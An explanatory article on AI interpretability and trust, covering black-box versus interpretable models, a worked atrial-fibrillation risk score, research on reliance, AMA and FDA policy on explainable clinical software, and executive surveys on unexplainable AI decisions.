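# Interpretability and trust in AI: why doctors and executives object to opaque systems, and whether accuracy should outweigh explanation

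## What makes an AI system opaque, and what trusting it means

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a person can follow how a system gets from its input to its output. It became disputed as hospitals, banks and courts adopted machine learning for high-stakes decisions, which can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood. In machine learning, a developer gives an algorithm a large set of past cases with known outcomes instead of writing out the rules. The algorithm then produces a model, which is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, that predicts the outcome of a new case. A model for CT scans, for instance, estimates the probability that a scan shows a cancerous tumour. The estimate may be very reliable, but the doctor may have no way of finding out how the model produced it. People disagree about how much this matters, partly because writers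 use the same words for different things.

### Complexity and secrecy

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a leading critic of such models, identifies two causes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A model can be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it can be proprietary, so outsiders never see the formula.

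Neural networks are opaque, even to people with full access to them, because they are complex. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called parameters set during training. Anyone who has the network's file can look up each parameter and could, given enough years, repeat each multiplication. But a large network has billions of parameters, and a single one does not usually represent anything a doctor would recognise, such as age or blood pressure.

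COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, is opaque mostly because its owner keeps the formula secret. It takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin has evidence that the formula is not very complicated, so publishing it would remove most of the opacity. Publishing a neural network would not make it understandable straight away, but researchers would know which variables go in and what form the model has, and could try to analyse its parts. With a secret model, they may not even be able to run a test case. Some models are both secret and too complicated to understand. Rudin points out that competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very short formula, so an owner who wants to keep it secret has a commercial incentive to make it longer.

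The other extreme is a score that a doctor can add up by hand. Untreated atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, raises the risk of stroke about five-fold. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, lower that risk but can cause serious bleeding, so somebody has to decide which patients should take them. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) proposes a points score for this, CHA2DS2-VA, whose name abbreviates its items. A 76-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes scores as follows.

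| Item | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or similar clotting event | 2 | 0 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

The guideline recommends anticoagulants at 2 points or more, so this patient qualifies. The doctor can also work out whether an error would change the advice. If the diabetes diagnosis is wrong, for example, the total falls to 3 and the patient still qualifies. She can also see that kidney disease and cancer earn no points, and the ESC asks clinicians to weigh such factors separately.

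Even with a score like this, reading the seven items does not reveal which patients were studied to derive it. According to MDCalc, an online library of medical calculators, the study behind this version excluded everyone aged 75 or over, which includes the patient in the table. A score can also be easy to read without being accurate. ESC itself calls the predictive value of stroke scores "generally modest".

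### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

CHA2DS2-VA is an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, calls such models "glass box" models and adds that they are easy to describe and alter. The other way to understand how a model reaches its output is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a black box's output afterwards without changing the black box.

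Post hoc explanations can be local or global. A local explanation covers a single output. The best-known example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the result. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example with a curve showing how predicted risk changes as age rises from 20 to 90. Both kinds are separate from the model, so they can misdescribe it. How well an explanation matches the model is called its faithfulness, and researchers dispute how faithful the usual methods are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation serves as the explanation.

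Many sources use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat this confusion as a central problem of the field, and their own proposal departs from both usages. They argue that a neural network is already explainable in the sense used in philosophy of science, because a longer and messier explanation is still an explanation, only harder to understand. By their definition, interpretation means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. Few people outside philosophy use the words this way, but the choice of word can matter a great deal, because a hospital that demands "explainable AI" might be asking for a points score or for a coloured patch on top of an X-ray.

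Interpretability covers several properties. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), a much-cited essay whose distinctions most later writers borrow, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc interpretation, which rationalises an output afterwards. Transparency has three levels. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Post hoc interpretations use words, pictures or comparable cases, and may not show how the model produced the output.

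CHA2DS2-VA is plainly simulatable. It is also decomposable, though a little less neatly than it looks. The risk of stroke rises continuously with age, but a patient with no other risk factor goes from 1 point to 2 on their 75th birthday. ESC says that the two points from age 75 are for practicality.

Lipton argues that linear models (weighted sums) are not always more interpretable than neural networks, though people often say they are. A weighted sum with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to step through than a compact neural network. The weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Human beings fail all the transparency tests too, so they are interpretable, if at all, only in the post hoc sense. Nobody can step through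 a radiologist's brain, and a radiologist may explain a decision by a different process from the one that produced it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are opaque because they are very large and complex neural networks. A company that keeps a model's parameters to itself adds secrecy, but publishing them would not remove the complexity. Unusually for opaque systems, language models can give fluent reasons for their answers when a user asks. In Lipton's scheme, reasons that a model writes after its answer are a post hoc text explanation. His own example, from before chatbots, paired a program that chose actions in a game with a second model, trained on explanations by human players, that put the program's strategy into words. Those words might be plausible and still not describe how the program chose. In a language model, one network can produce both the answer and the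 reasons, but the reasons don't make the computation behind the answer readable, and they may not be the real ones.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual complaint that nobody can trust a black box can mean either that people are unwilling to rely on it or that it doesn't merit their reliance. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on an AI where there is risk and uncertainty, and trustworthiness as a property of the AI that justifies this willingness. Trust depends partly on how good the system is, but also on the user's expertise and personality, so a user can trust a bad system too much or a good one too little. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a doctor who trusts an accurate system because she likes its interface has unwarranted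 trust, even if no patient is harmed.

Trustworthiness is harder to define, and the dispute over black boxes is largely about what it requires. Lipton observes that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But someone about to hand over control may also care which cases the model gets wrong. If it makes mistakes only where humans do too, handing over control makes the results no worse. If it fails on cases that any competent person would get right, there is a reason to keep a person supervising it, even if its average accuracy is high.

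Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review experiments on both in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn against inferring one from the other. Someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether people use the advice well. To find out, researchers have to look at individual decisions and check whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it, which gives four possible cases. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) name these cases in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

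| | Person followed the advice | Person overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| Advice wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right (top left) and overriding it when it is wrong (bottom right). Overreliance means following wrong advice (bottom left), and underreliance means overriding right advice (top right). People can rely on a system more without getting better at judging when to rely on it. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some of them also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. These participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although agreement did not make the advice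 more likely to be right, and they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Pricing cars in an online study is very different from treating patients. Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have been right 75% of the time, but Raees and Papangelis would call that compliance, not appropriate reliance. Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily improve on the AI's performance. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

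Some experimenters ask for the person's own decision before showing the advice, which changes what counts as overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as dropping a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one. Keeping the correct answer is correct self-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance. These categories leave out a person who starts out wrong and then gets wrong advice, although the table above would count following that advice as detrimental adherence. Rates of overreliance from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

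### How researchers measure accuracy

Three measures come up often in the evidence. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a cohort of about 10,000 patients with atrial fibrillation, *Improvement in risk prediction for patients with atrial fibrillation* reports that the CHA2DS2-VA score had an AUC of 0.650 for a composite of bad outcomes. Given one patient who had such an outcome and one who did not, the score ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time, again counting ties as half.

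Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags at a given cut-off. If it flags 90 of 100 patients who have a tumour, its sensitivity is 90%. A model that flags everybody reaches 100%, so researchers normally also report specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag.

External validation means testing a model on people or places that were not used to build it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score*, built a new stroke score from 20,517 patients in one international registry, then applied it unchanged to 8,309 patients from separate European and Asia-Pacific registries. Its C-index, the counterpart of the AUC for studies that follow people over time, fell from 0.661 to 0.652, compared with 0.616 for CHA2DS2-VA on the same outside patients. The new score therefore performed almost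 as well on outside patients as on the original ones, though missing data forced the researchers to drop nearly half of the outside patients. Neither score ranks patients especially well, and both are simple enough to add up on paper.

### The main positions

A doctor cannot tell from any of these figures whether the patient in front of her is one of the errors. The dispute is about what to do in that situation, and much of it rests on the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, the claim that making a model easier to understand makes its predictions worse. Erasmus and colleagues show that this claim can lead to an odd conclusion. If the most accurate systems are the least explainable, and nobody can judge whether a system is trustworthy without an explanation, then high accuracy is an obstacle to judging trustworthiness, when one would expect it to count in a system's favour.

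Many doctors object to acting on a recommendation whose reasons they cannot check, because they remain responsible for the patient. Business leaders hesitate over automated decisions they could not explain to the people who hold them to account. Others argue that people affected by a decision must be able to understand it in order to contest it. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of black boxes, and regards the supposed loss of accuracy as mostly a myth. The philosopher Alex John London and his supporters give more weight to tested accuracy than to explanation, and point out that human experts often cannot explain their judgements either. Researchers who develop post hoc methods hope to keep the black box, along with any accuracy it adds, and explain its outputs afterwards.

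## Why doctors object to systems that cannot explain their output

The demand that medical software give reasons for its advice predates the systems now in dispute. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout argued that a program built to act as an expert consultant must be able to justify its recommendations in terms its user understands. He thought it was not enough to list the steps the program had followed, because a list does not show why the steps were sensible. In 2018 two physicians, Edward Shortliffe and Martín Sepúlveda, set a similar requirement for machine learning in the medical journal *JAMA*. They were writing about clinical decision support, software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to a clinician.

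Doctors who object to unexplained output compare the software with a human consultant. A family doctor who asks a cardiologist about a patient expects a recommendation with reasons. If the cardiologist recommends an anticoagulant because nothing in the history suggests a risk of bleeding, a family doctor who knows the patient had a stomach ulcer last year can see the mistake, which the recommendation alone would not have revealed.

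But doctors also rely every day on laboratory tests that give no reasons for individual results. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) compares AI systems with these tests and distinguishes two levels of explanation. The first is how a method reaches its results in general, which for a blood test means the chemical reactions involved. The second is why it gave a particular result for a particular patient. Laboratory tests offer only the first. An AI system can offer the first by ranking the inputs that matter most overall, and the second by showing which inputs drove a single prediction. Amann and colleagues think the first level may be enough for some uses, depending on the risk, while others will regularly need the second.

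Laboratory tests also leave more to the doctor. She has to interpret a potassium level alongside many other facts, whereas an AI system's recommendation already includes an interpretation. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, its science council objected in a 2025 report that an unexplained algorithm takes the clinician's training and expertise out of the decision. Clinicians may feel compelled to act on its output without knowing where it came from or being able to judge whether it is right.

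### Answering for the decision

A doctor has to answer for her decision whether she follows a system's recommendation or ignores it, so she needs grounds for either choice. She needs them most when she and the system disagree. Amann and colleagues argue that an explanation helps settle the disagreement whichever side is mistaken. Suppose a system advises against anticoagulants for the 76-year-old with atrial fibrillation described earlier. If the explanation shows that the system took the patient's age as 67, the doctor can override it with some confidence. If it points to a falling platelet count that the doctor had missed, she can change her mind.

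Without an explanation, a doctor can judge the system's answer only by its track record. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. If she knows nothing else, her best policy is to defer to the system every time, even though she will sometimes be right. Her own judgement then never changes the outcome, although she remains responsible for it. To do better, she needs a way to identify the 8 cases. An explanation might provide that, and so might a warning that the patient is unlike the people in the training data.

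Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, such as those that arise when the training data left out certain kinds of patients. Random errors, such as those caused by noise or mistakes in the records, are much harder to spot. They concede that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with a system. They worry that doctors who cannot challenge a black box's output will follow it dogmatically to protect themselves from blame, which they call defensive medicine.

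The legal objection is that a doctor who follows an unexplained recommendation cannot defend it well in court if the patient is harmed. The doctor can only say that the recommendation seemed reasonable, and has no answer if the patient's lawyer replies that the injury proves it was not. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, quotes this argument and the case against it. Opponents argue that courts ask whether a doctor acted with reasonable care, and that doctors already answer for their use of machines, such as MRI scanners, whose workings they could not describe. They add that expert witnesses might learn more from a system's training and validation records than from its explanation of one output.

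Blackman and Veerapen side with the second group but reject the MRI comparison, because the radiologists who read the scans understand the physics. They prefer a comparison with clinical practice guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them, weigh them against other evidence and depart from them when they see fit. They think doctors can treat a black box's output the same way. The comparison is only partly apt, because a guideline can include the basis for its recommendations. The European stroke score's cut-off at 75, for instance, was openly chosen for practical reasons, and a doctor with a fit 75-year-old patient can take that into account. If a black box returns only a probability, she has no similar information to help her decide how much weight to give it.

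Changing who is liable could also remove some of the legal difficulty, even if the systems still could not explain their output. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints existing AMA policy, under which physicians should not be liable for the performance of an AI tool if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. Developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and anyone who mandates the use of a system should be liable if the mandate prevents doctors from limiting the harm. Such rules would protect doctors from lawsuits but would not help them decide whether to follow a system's advice.

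### The patient's consent

Patients give informed consent when they agree to a procedure after a doctor has explained what it involves and its risks. Amann and colleagues argue that if AI helped to produce a recommendation, the doctor must explain the AI too. They compare this to an MRI scan, where the patient needs to hear the core principles and risks but not every detail, and say that doctors cannot explain an opaque system even at that level. A patient who later learns that the advice came from such a system may fairly ask for an explanation that the doctor cannot give.

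Yet Amann and colleagues set a modest minimum. They say doctors should at least be able to describe what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor could tell a patient all of that about a neural network whose parameters nobody understands.

Amann and colleagues make a stronger argument about values. A system built to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient would refuse if she cared more about avoiding suffering, and the recommendation alone would not reveal the conflict. They conclude that the patient has to understand which variables matter and how the system weighs them. But a developer can disclose that a system is built to maximise survival without being able to explain any single output, and the doctor can then ask the patient whether survival matters most to her. The example is therefore a good argument for disclosing a system's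 objective, but a weaker one for explaining each recommendation.

Critics reply that consent has always concerned risks and benefits, not mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen add that many medical diagnoses come without explanations. An idiopathic illness has no known cause, and doctors reach a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out everything else. Blackman and Veerapen suspect a double standard, because nobody argues that patients with such diagnoses cannot consent to treatment.

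They also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If the doctor has other knowledge to compare with the output, she can explain her own reasoning to the patient even though the system is opaque. If she has no other knowledge, she couldn't assess an explanation anyway and would have to rely on the system's test results. The second half of this argument overlooks doctors who know enough to catch a bad reason but not enough to make the choice alone. Many doctors who use decision support will be in that position. For example, a general practitioner who could not choose between two chemotherapy drugs could still notice that the system had assumed healthy kidneys in a patient on dialysis.

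Under the AMA policy that Tyroch reprints, the physician or the patient should be told when AI affects a medical decision at the point of care, and the patient should be able to ask for a further review by a licensed clinician.

### Whether explanation is necessary

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 for peer-reviewed articles that argued about whether clinical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus among the 34 that qualified, and no trend over time. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show explanation to be necessary. They make an exception for black boxes that make decisions without a clinician, because fair procedure and European fundamental rights are strong grounds against them. They object that many defenders of explainability treat every black box as if it were of this kind, when in most proposals a doctor would consider the output along with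 everything else she knows.

This verdict does not settle the matter, because a doctor who can practise responsibly without explanations may still practise better with them. The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend clinicians' preference for interpretable systems even when those systems are somewhat less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen also answer many of the objections by pointing out that a clinician stays in charge. This fits poorly with evidence they cite themselves, that clinicians "struggle to consistently distinguish between accurate and inaccurate AI predictions". They use it to argue against expecting explanations to help doctors catch errors, but it is at least as strong a reason to doubt that doctors will catch errors without explanations.

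Amann and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that explainability is necessary, but they allow, in discussing the law, that performance can be sufficient where no explanation is possible. Elsewhere in the paper they find it hard to imagine how any black box could serve the patient's good, and they do not reconcile the two statements. If the concession stands, the two sides may be fairly close on a well-tested system that nobody knows how to explain and that only advises a doctor. They still disagree about systems that a developer could explain but has chosen not to.

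### The American Medical Association's policy of 2025

In June 2025 the American Medical Association's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, made explanation the default for clinical AI. It acted on Report 8 of the Council on Science and Public Health, "Explainability of Artificial/Augmented Intelligence and Machine Learning Algorithms". The council acknowledged that "the concept of explainability is hard to explain" (quoted in Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*).

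Under the policy, clinical AI tools should be expected to be explainable and to have data on safety and efficacy. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and need at least safety and efficacy data before anyone adopts or approves them. The AMA therefore leaves some room for a black box, provided that someone has tested it and can say why an explainable tool would be unsuitable. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee E* (2025), which prints the council's draft beside the adopted text, shows that the requirement to justify exceptions was added after the draft.

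A second amendment changed who has to be able to use the explanation. The council's draft required a "trained expert" to find it interpretable and actionable, which might have allowed explanations that only a data scientist could follow. The adopted text requires a "qualified human", which the older policy reprinted by Tyroch defines as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same medical service without AI. If that definition applies here, the test is sensible for software that reads mammograms, but harder to apply to software that predicts something no physician can predict unaided, because nobody would be qualified to judge the explanation. The AMA's press release uses the looser phrase "physicians, and other qualified humans".

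Under the policy, developers may not certify their own products, and only an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical specialty society, should decide whether an algorithm is explainable. This would stop a company from attaching a coloured heat map to its output and advertising it as explainable AI. But the policy does not describe how the third party should decide. An explanation has to show how the device arrived at its output, and a doctor has to be able to interpret it and act on it. Doctors can easily find an explanation clear and useful even when it misdescribes the model. There is no test for this, so a specialty society would have to devise one.

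The delegates also ruled that explainability is no substitute for other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. The AMA agrees with those who put testing first, since a plausible explanation does not show that patients do better, but it also asks for an explanation.

The last provision concerns trade secrets. Intellectual property deserves some protection, but fear of infringement should not outweigh the need for explanation, and it does not cancel a patient's right to transparency and autonomy. This provision addresses opacity caused by secrecy, so a developer could no longer cite trade secrets to justify hiding a short formula. It does much less about opacity caused by complexity, which disclosure alone does not remove.

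AMA policy determines what the association lobbies for and does not bind developers or hospitals. The delegates also told the AMA to work with experts to define key concepts in medical AI.

### Decision support and insurers in 2026

A year later the delegates addressed the evidence behind AI recommendations. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that they were responding to another report from the science council, which listed opaque reasoning and the fabrications of generative models among the unsolved problems. Under the new policy, physicians should have enough information to make sound decisions with AI decision support. Depending on the tool, this may include the sources of its data and a grading of the medical evidence, so that a doctor can see whether a recommendation rests on, for example, randomised trials or expert opinion.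 The AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and validating the evidence.

This is a request for a different kind of reason from the one sought in the 2025 policy. When a chatbot recommends a drug and cites two trials, the doctor can read the trials and judge whether they support the recommendation, which is close to what Swartout meant by justification. She still does not know how the network produced it. For large language models this may also be the more practical request, since a doctor can check a citation today but nobody can yet fully explain the computation. However, a good citation may have had no influence on the answer, so the doctor cannot use it to tell whether the model will go wrong with the next patient.

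The delegates were stricter with insurers. American health plans often require doctors to get the insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, and increasingly use algorithms to refuse, reduce or end coverage. The AMA will press for laws requiring plans to give the physician and the patient the specific clinical logic, evidence and version history of any algorithm behind an adverse decision. The version history matters because an algorithm may apply a guideline that doctors have since abandoned. Auditors should examine these tools at least once a year, and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) adds that the AMA opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review of coverage.

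The same article cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was leading to more refusals of prior authorisation, and 75% said that refusals had increased over the past five years. The second figure covers refusals of every kind, and neither shows that AI caused the increase. The doctor does not choose an insurer's algorithm, cannot override it and has an interest in contesting its output, so defenders of the tool cannot reply that a clinician remains in charge.

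The delegates want laws requiring that the treating physician direct the use of tools that diagnose or prescribe with some autonomy, and that the developer have transparent, auditable data on the tools' safety and efficacy. Henry notes that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, afterwards published an article on a pilot of autonomous prescribing in Utah. The AMA represents physicians, and rules that keep a physician in every decision also protect physicians' work, which is a reason to judge its arguments on their merits rather than on the organisation's authority.

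### The US rule on independent review

Under American law, whether a clinician can check a system's advice can affect whether the system counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four criteria. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption.

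1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's written report.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

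Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device and comes under FDA oversight, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The law thus permits black boxes but leaves the FDA to oversee them, while exempting software whose advice the doctor can check for herself. The AMA, by contrast, wants both explanation and evidence of safety. Many of the best-known medical neural networks cannot qualify for the exemption. A model that reads CT scans, for example, fails the first criterion, so it is a device however good its explanations are.

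The FDA (2026) recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm generally works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether her own patients resemble those in the data. With each recommendation it makes, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. The FDA's recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, and they do not exclude machine learning. Developers may also meet the criterion in other ways.

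The FDA's hypothetical examples make the line clearer.

| Software | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease from their age and daily steps | Yes, if it meets the other criteria | Explains how it uses the two inputs, compares the patient with similar people and flags days with missing data |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram from the patient's record and the radiologist's report | No | Does not disclose its inputs adequately, give details of its datasets or show which variables mattered most |
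| Ranks depression treatments from a database of clinical studies | No | Withholds the full study reports and does not identify the studies that best match the patient |
| Raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis | No | Gives a specific, time-critical output |

In the mammogram example, the developer has trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and measured its performance against later cancer detection. The software is still a device, partly because doctors cannot see how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, and partly because they aren't told the key variables behind each recommendation. A large training set and a performance summary don't let doctors review the basis for a recommendation. However, the FDA doesn't require doctors to follow the whole calculation, and its recommendations on this criterion include no test of whether the listed variables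 accurately reflect how the model works. A black box with a good post hoc explanation might therefore avoid being classed as a device, although the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more of a black box their software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. The FDA reasons that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases under time pressure. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can be exempt from regulation, but software that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. The value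 of an explanation therefore depends on whether the doctor has time to read it, and not only on the system that produces it.

The FDA kept its overall approach in the 2026 guidance, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, but still has not defined "time-critical". Under the guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

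### Trust and use in practice

Meeting a professional body's demands may not win people's trust. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that the public trusts accurate clinical AI more than understandable AI. Robeznieks lists clinical evidence and guidance on implementation among the things physicians still need to adopt AI tools, and a developer could supply both for a black box.

Meanwhile, doctors have taken up AI quickly. In AMA surveys, 38% of physicians used AI at work in 2023 and 66% a year later, Robeznieks reports. Over the same period, the share who saw at least some advantage in AI barely moved, from 65% to 68%. By June 2026, use had more than doubled in three years, according to AMA data cited by Physicians Practice. That would put it above three-quarters of physicians.

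These figures do not show that doctors have dropped their objection, because they combine software that drafts consultation notes with software that helps with clinical decisions. Physicians Practice reports growth in both. A doctor can check a draft note against her memory of the consultation without knowing how the software wrote it, but she can't check a predicted risk of stroke that way.

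## Why business leaders hesitate over decisions they cannot explain

A doctor can reject an unexplained recommendation, but business software often makes the decision itself. A lender's model may refuse thousands of applicants before an employee reads a single refusal. The company has to answer for every refusal, even if it bought the model from someone else. Customers want to know why they were refused, auditors check that the company followed its own rules, and a regulator or a court may ask whether the model discriminates. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that a provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf.

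Executives also want explanations so they can correct mistakes. *Building AI trust*, an article by the management consultancy McKinsey, gives the example of fraud detection. Financial companies often struggle to understand why their systems flag particular transactions, and a false alarm can hurt both the customer and the company. Suppose a bank's model starts to block genuine card payments. If staff can see that most false alarms come from one input, such as a delivery address abroad, they can change how the model uses it. Otherwise, they may have to make the model less sensitive overall, which lets more fraud through.

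This argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers can often find such a pattern without understanding the model. They can sort the false alarms by country, amount and type of shop and see where the alarms cluster. But this only works with many errors, and it doesn't explain why a particular customer's payment failed.

Good test results are also of limited use when a company has to defend a decision in court. They can show that a model is accurate on average and treats men and women alike, but not why it refused a particular applicant, which is usually what the applicant wants to know.

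### What executives say in surveys

In surveys, many executives say they worry about AI decisions they cannot explain, although most of these surveys come from companies that sell products or services to address that worry. In McKinsey's 2024 survey on the state of AI, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. McKinsey advises companies on AI and uses these figures to recommend investing in explanation.

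Explanation is less prominent in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Between December 2025 and January 2026, the firm surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to wider use of AI agents, systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks. The risks they most often considered highly relevant were inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%). Respondents seem to worry more about what an agent might do than about whether anyone can explain it, though an opaque agent is also harder to predict.

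The most quoted figures come from an online survey that the Harris Poll conducted for the software company Dataiku (2025) in August 2025. It interviewed 812 "data leaders", from directors and vice-presidents to top executives, in eight countries. They worked for companies with annual revenue of at least about $1 billion.

- 80% thought an accurate but unexplainable AI decision riskier than a wrong but explainable one.
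- 52% had delayed or blocked the deployment of agents because of concerns about explainability.
- 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approval.
- 95% admitted that they lacked full visibility into how AI makes decisions.

The remaining 5% are surprising unless they use only simple models, since nobody has full visibility into a large neural network. The chief executive of Dataiku, which sells companies a platform for building and governing AI, concluded from the poll that more explainability, traceability and governance would rescue most failed projects.

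SAS, another software company that sells tools for governing AI, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. According to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), nearly 90% said agents played some part in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% trusted them. Respondents' most common reason for overriding an AI's decision was that it had not sufficiently explained how it reached its answer. They cited this more than twice as often as the output being wrong.

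Semafor takes this to mean that AI tools will not be widely adopted unless people know how they work. But the survey did not establish how many of the overridden decisions were right. If most were, the missing explanations led executives to reject good advice, which Mishra and colleagues call detrimental overriding. If many were wrong, the executives were right to be suspicious, even though they could not identify the errors.

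By contrast, only 17% of executives surveyed for *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* (2026), by the trade publisher PYMNTS, said a lack of trust in AI models was limiting AI's performance in their organisations. Far more named data quality (63%), budgets (49%) and governance processes (48%). The survey covered 65 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Asked whether the organisation or the technology was the greater constraint, 71% chose the organisation and 11% the technology.

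The sample was so small that 17% is about 11 people. The respondents worked in manufacturing, retail, construction and similar industries, and none worked for a bank or an insurer, where customers are most likely to demand reasons for a decision. An executive may also trust a pricing model and still not know how to defend it to an auditor, and some of the 48% who complained of governance processes may have had that problem in mind. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that opacity is the main obstacle for companies.

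### The gap between worry and use

The 80% figure makes more sense if the respondents were thinking about the next loan. Taken literally, it is odd, because a good loan earns money and a bad one loses it whether or not the bank can explain its decision. But a company can correct an error it understands, while a success it can't explain may not happen again. Yet a long record of accurate decisions is also evidence about the next one, and the published question did not mention a record.

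Another possible reason is fear of blame. Dataiku reports that 56% of data leaders in the same poll said they were the most likely to take the blame for losses from failed AI, while 46% said they were the most likely to get the credit for gains. Someone who expects to be blamed may well prefer a mistake he can explain. That preference resembles the defensive medicine that worried Amann and colleagues, and it may serve the executive better than the company.

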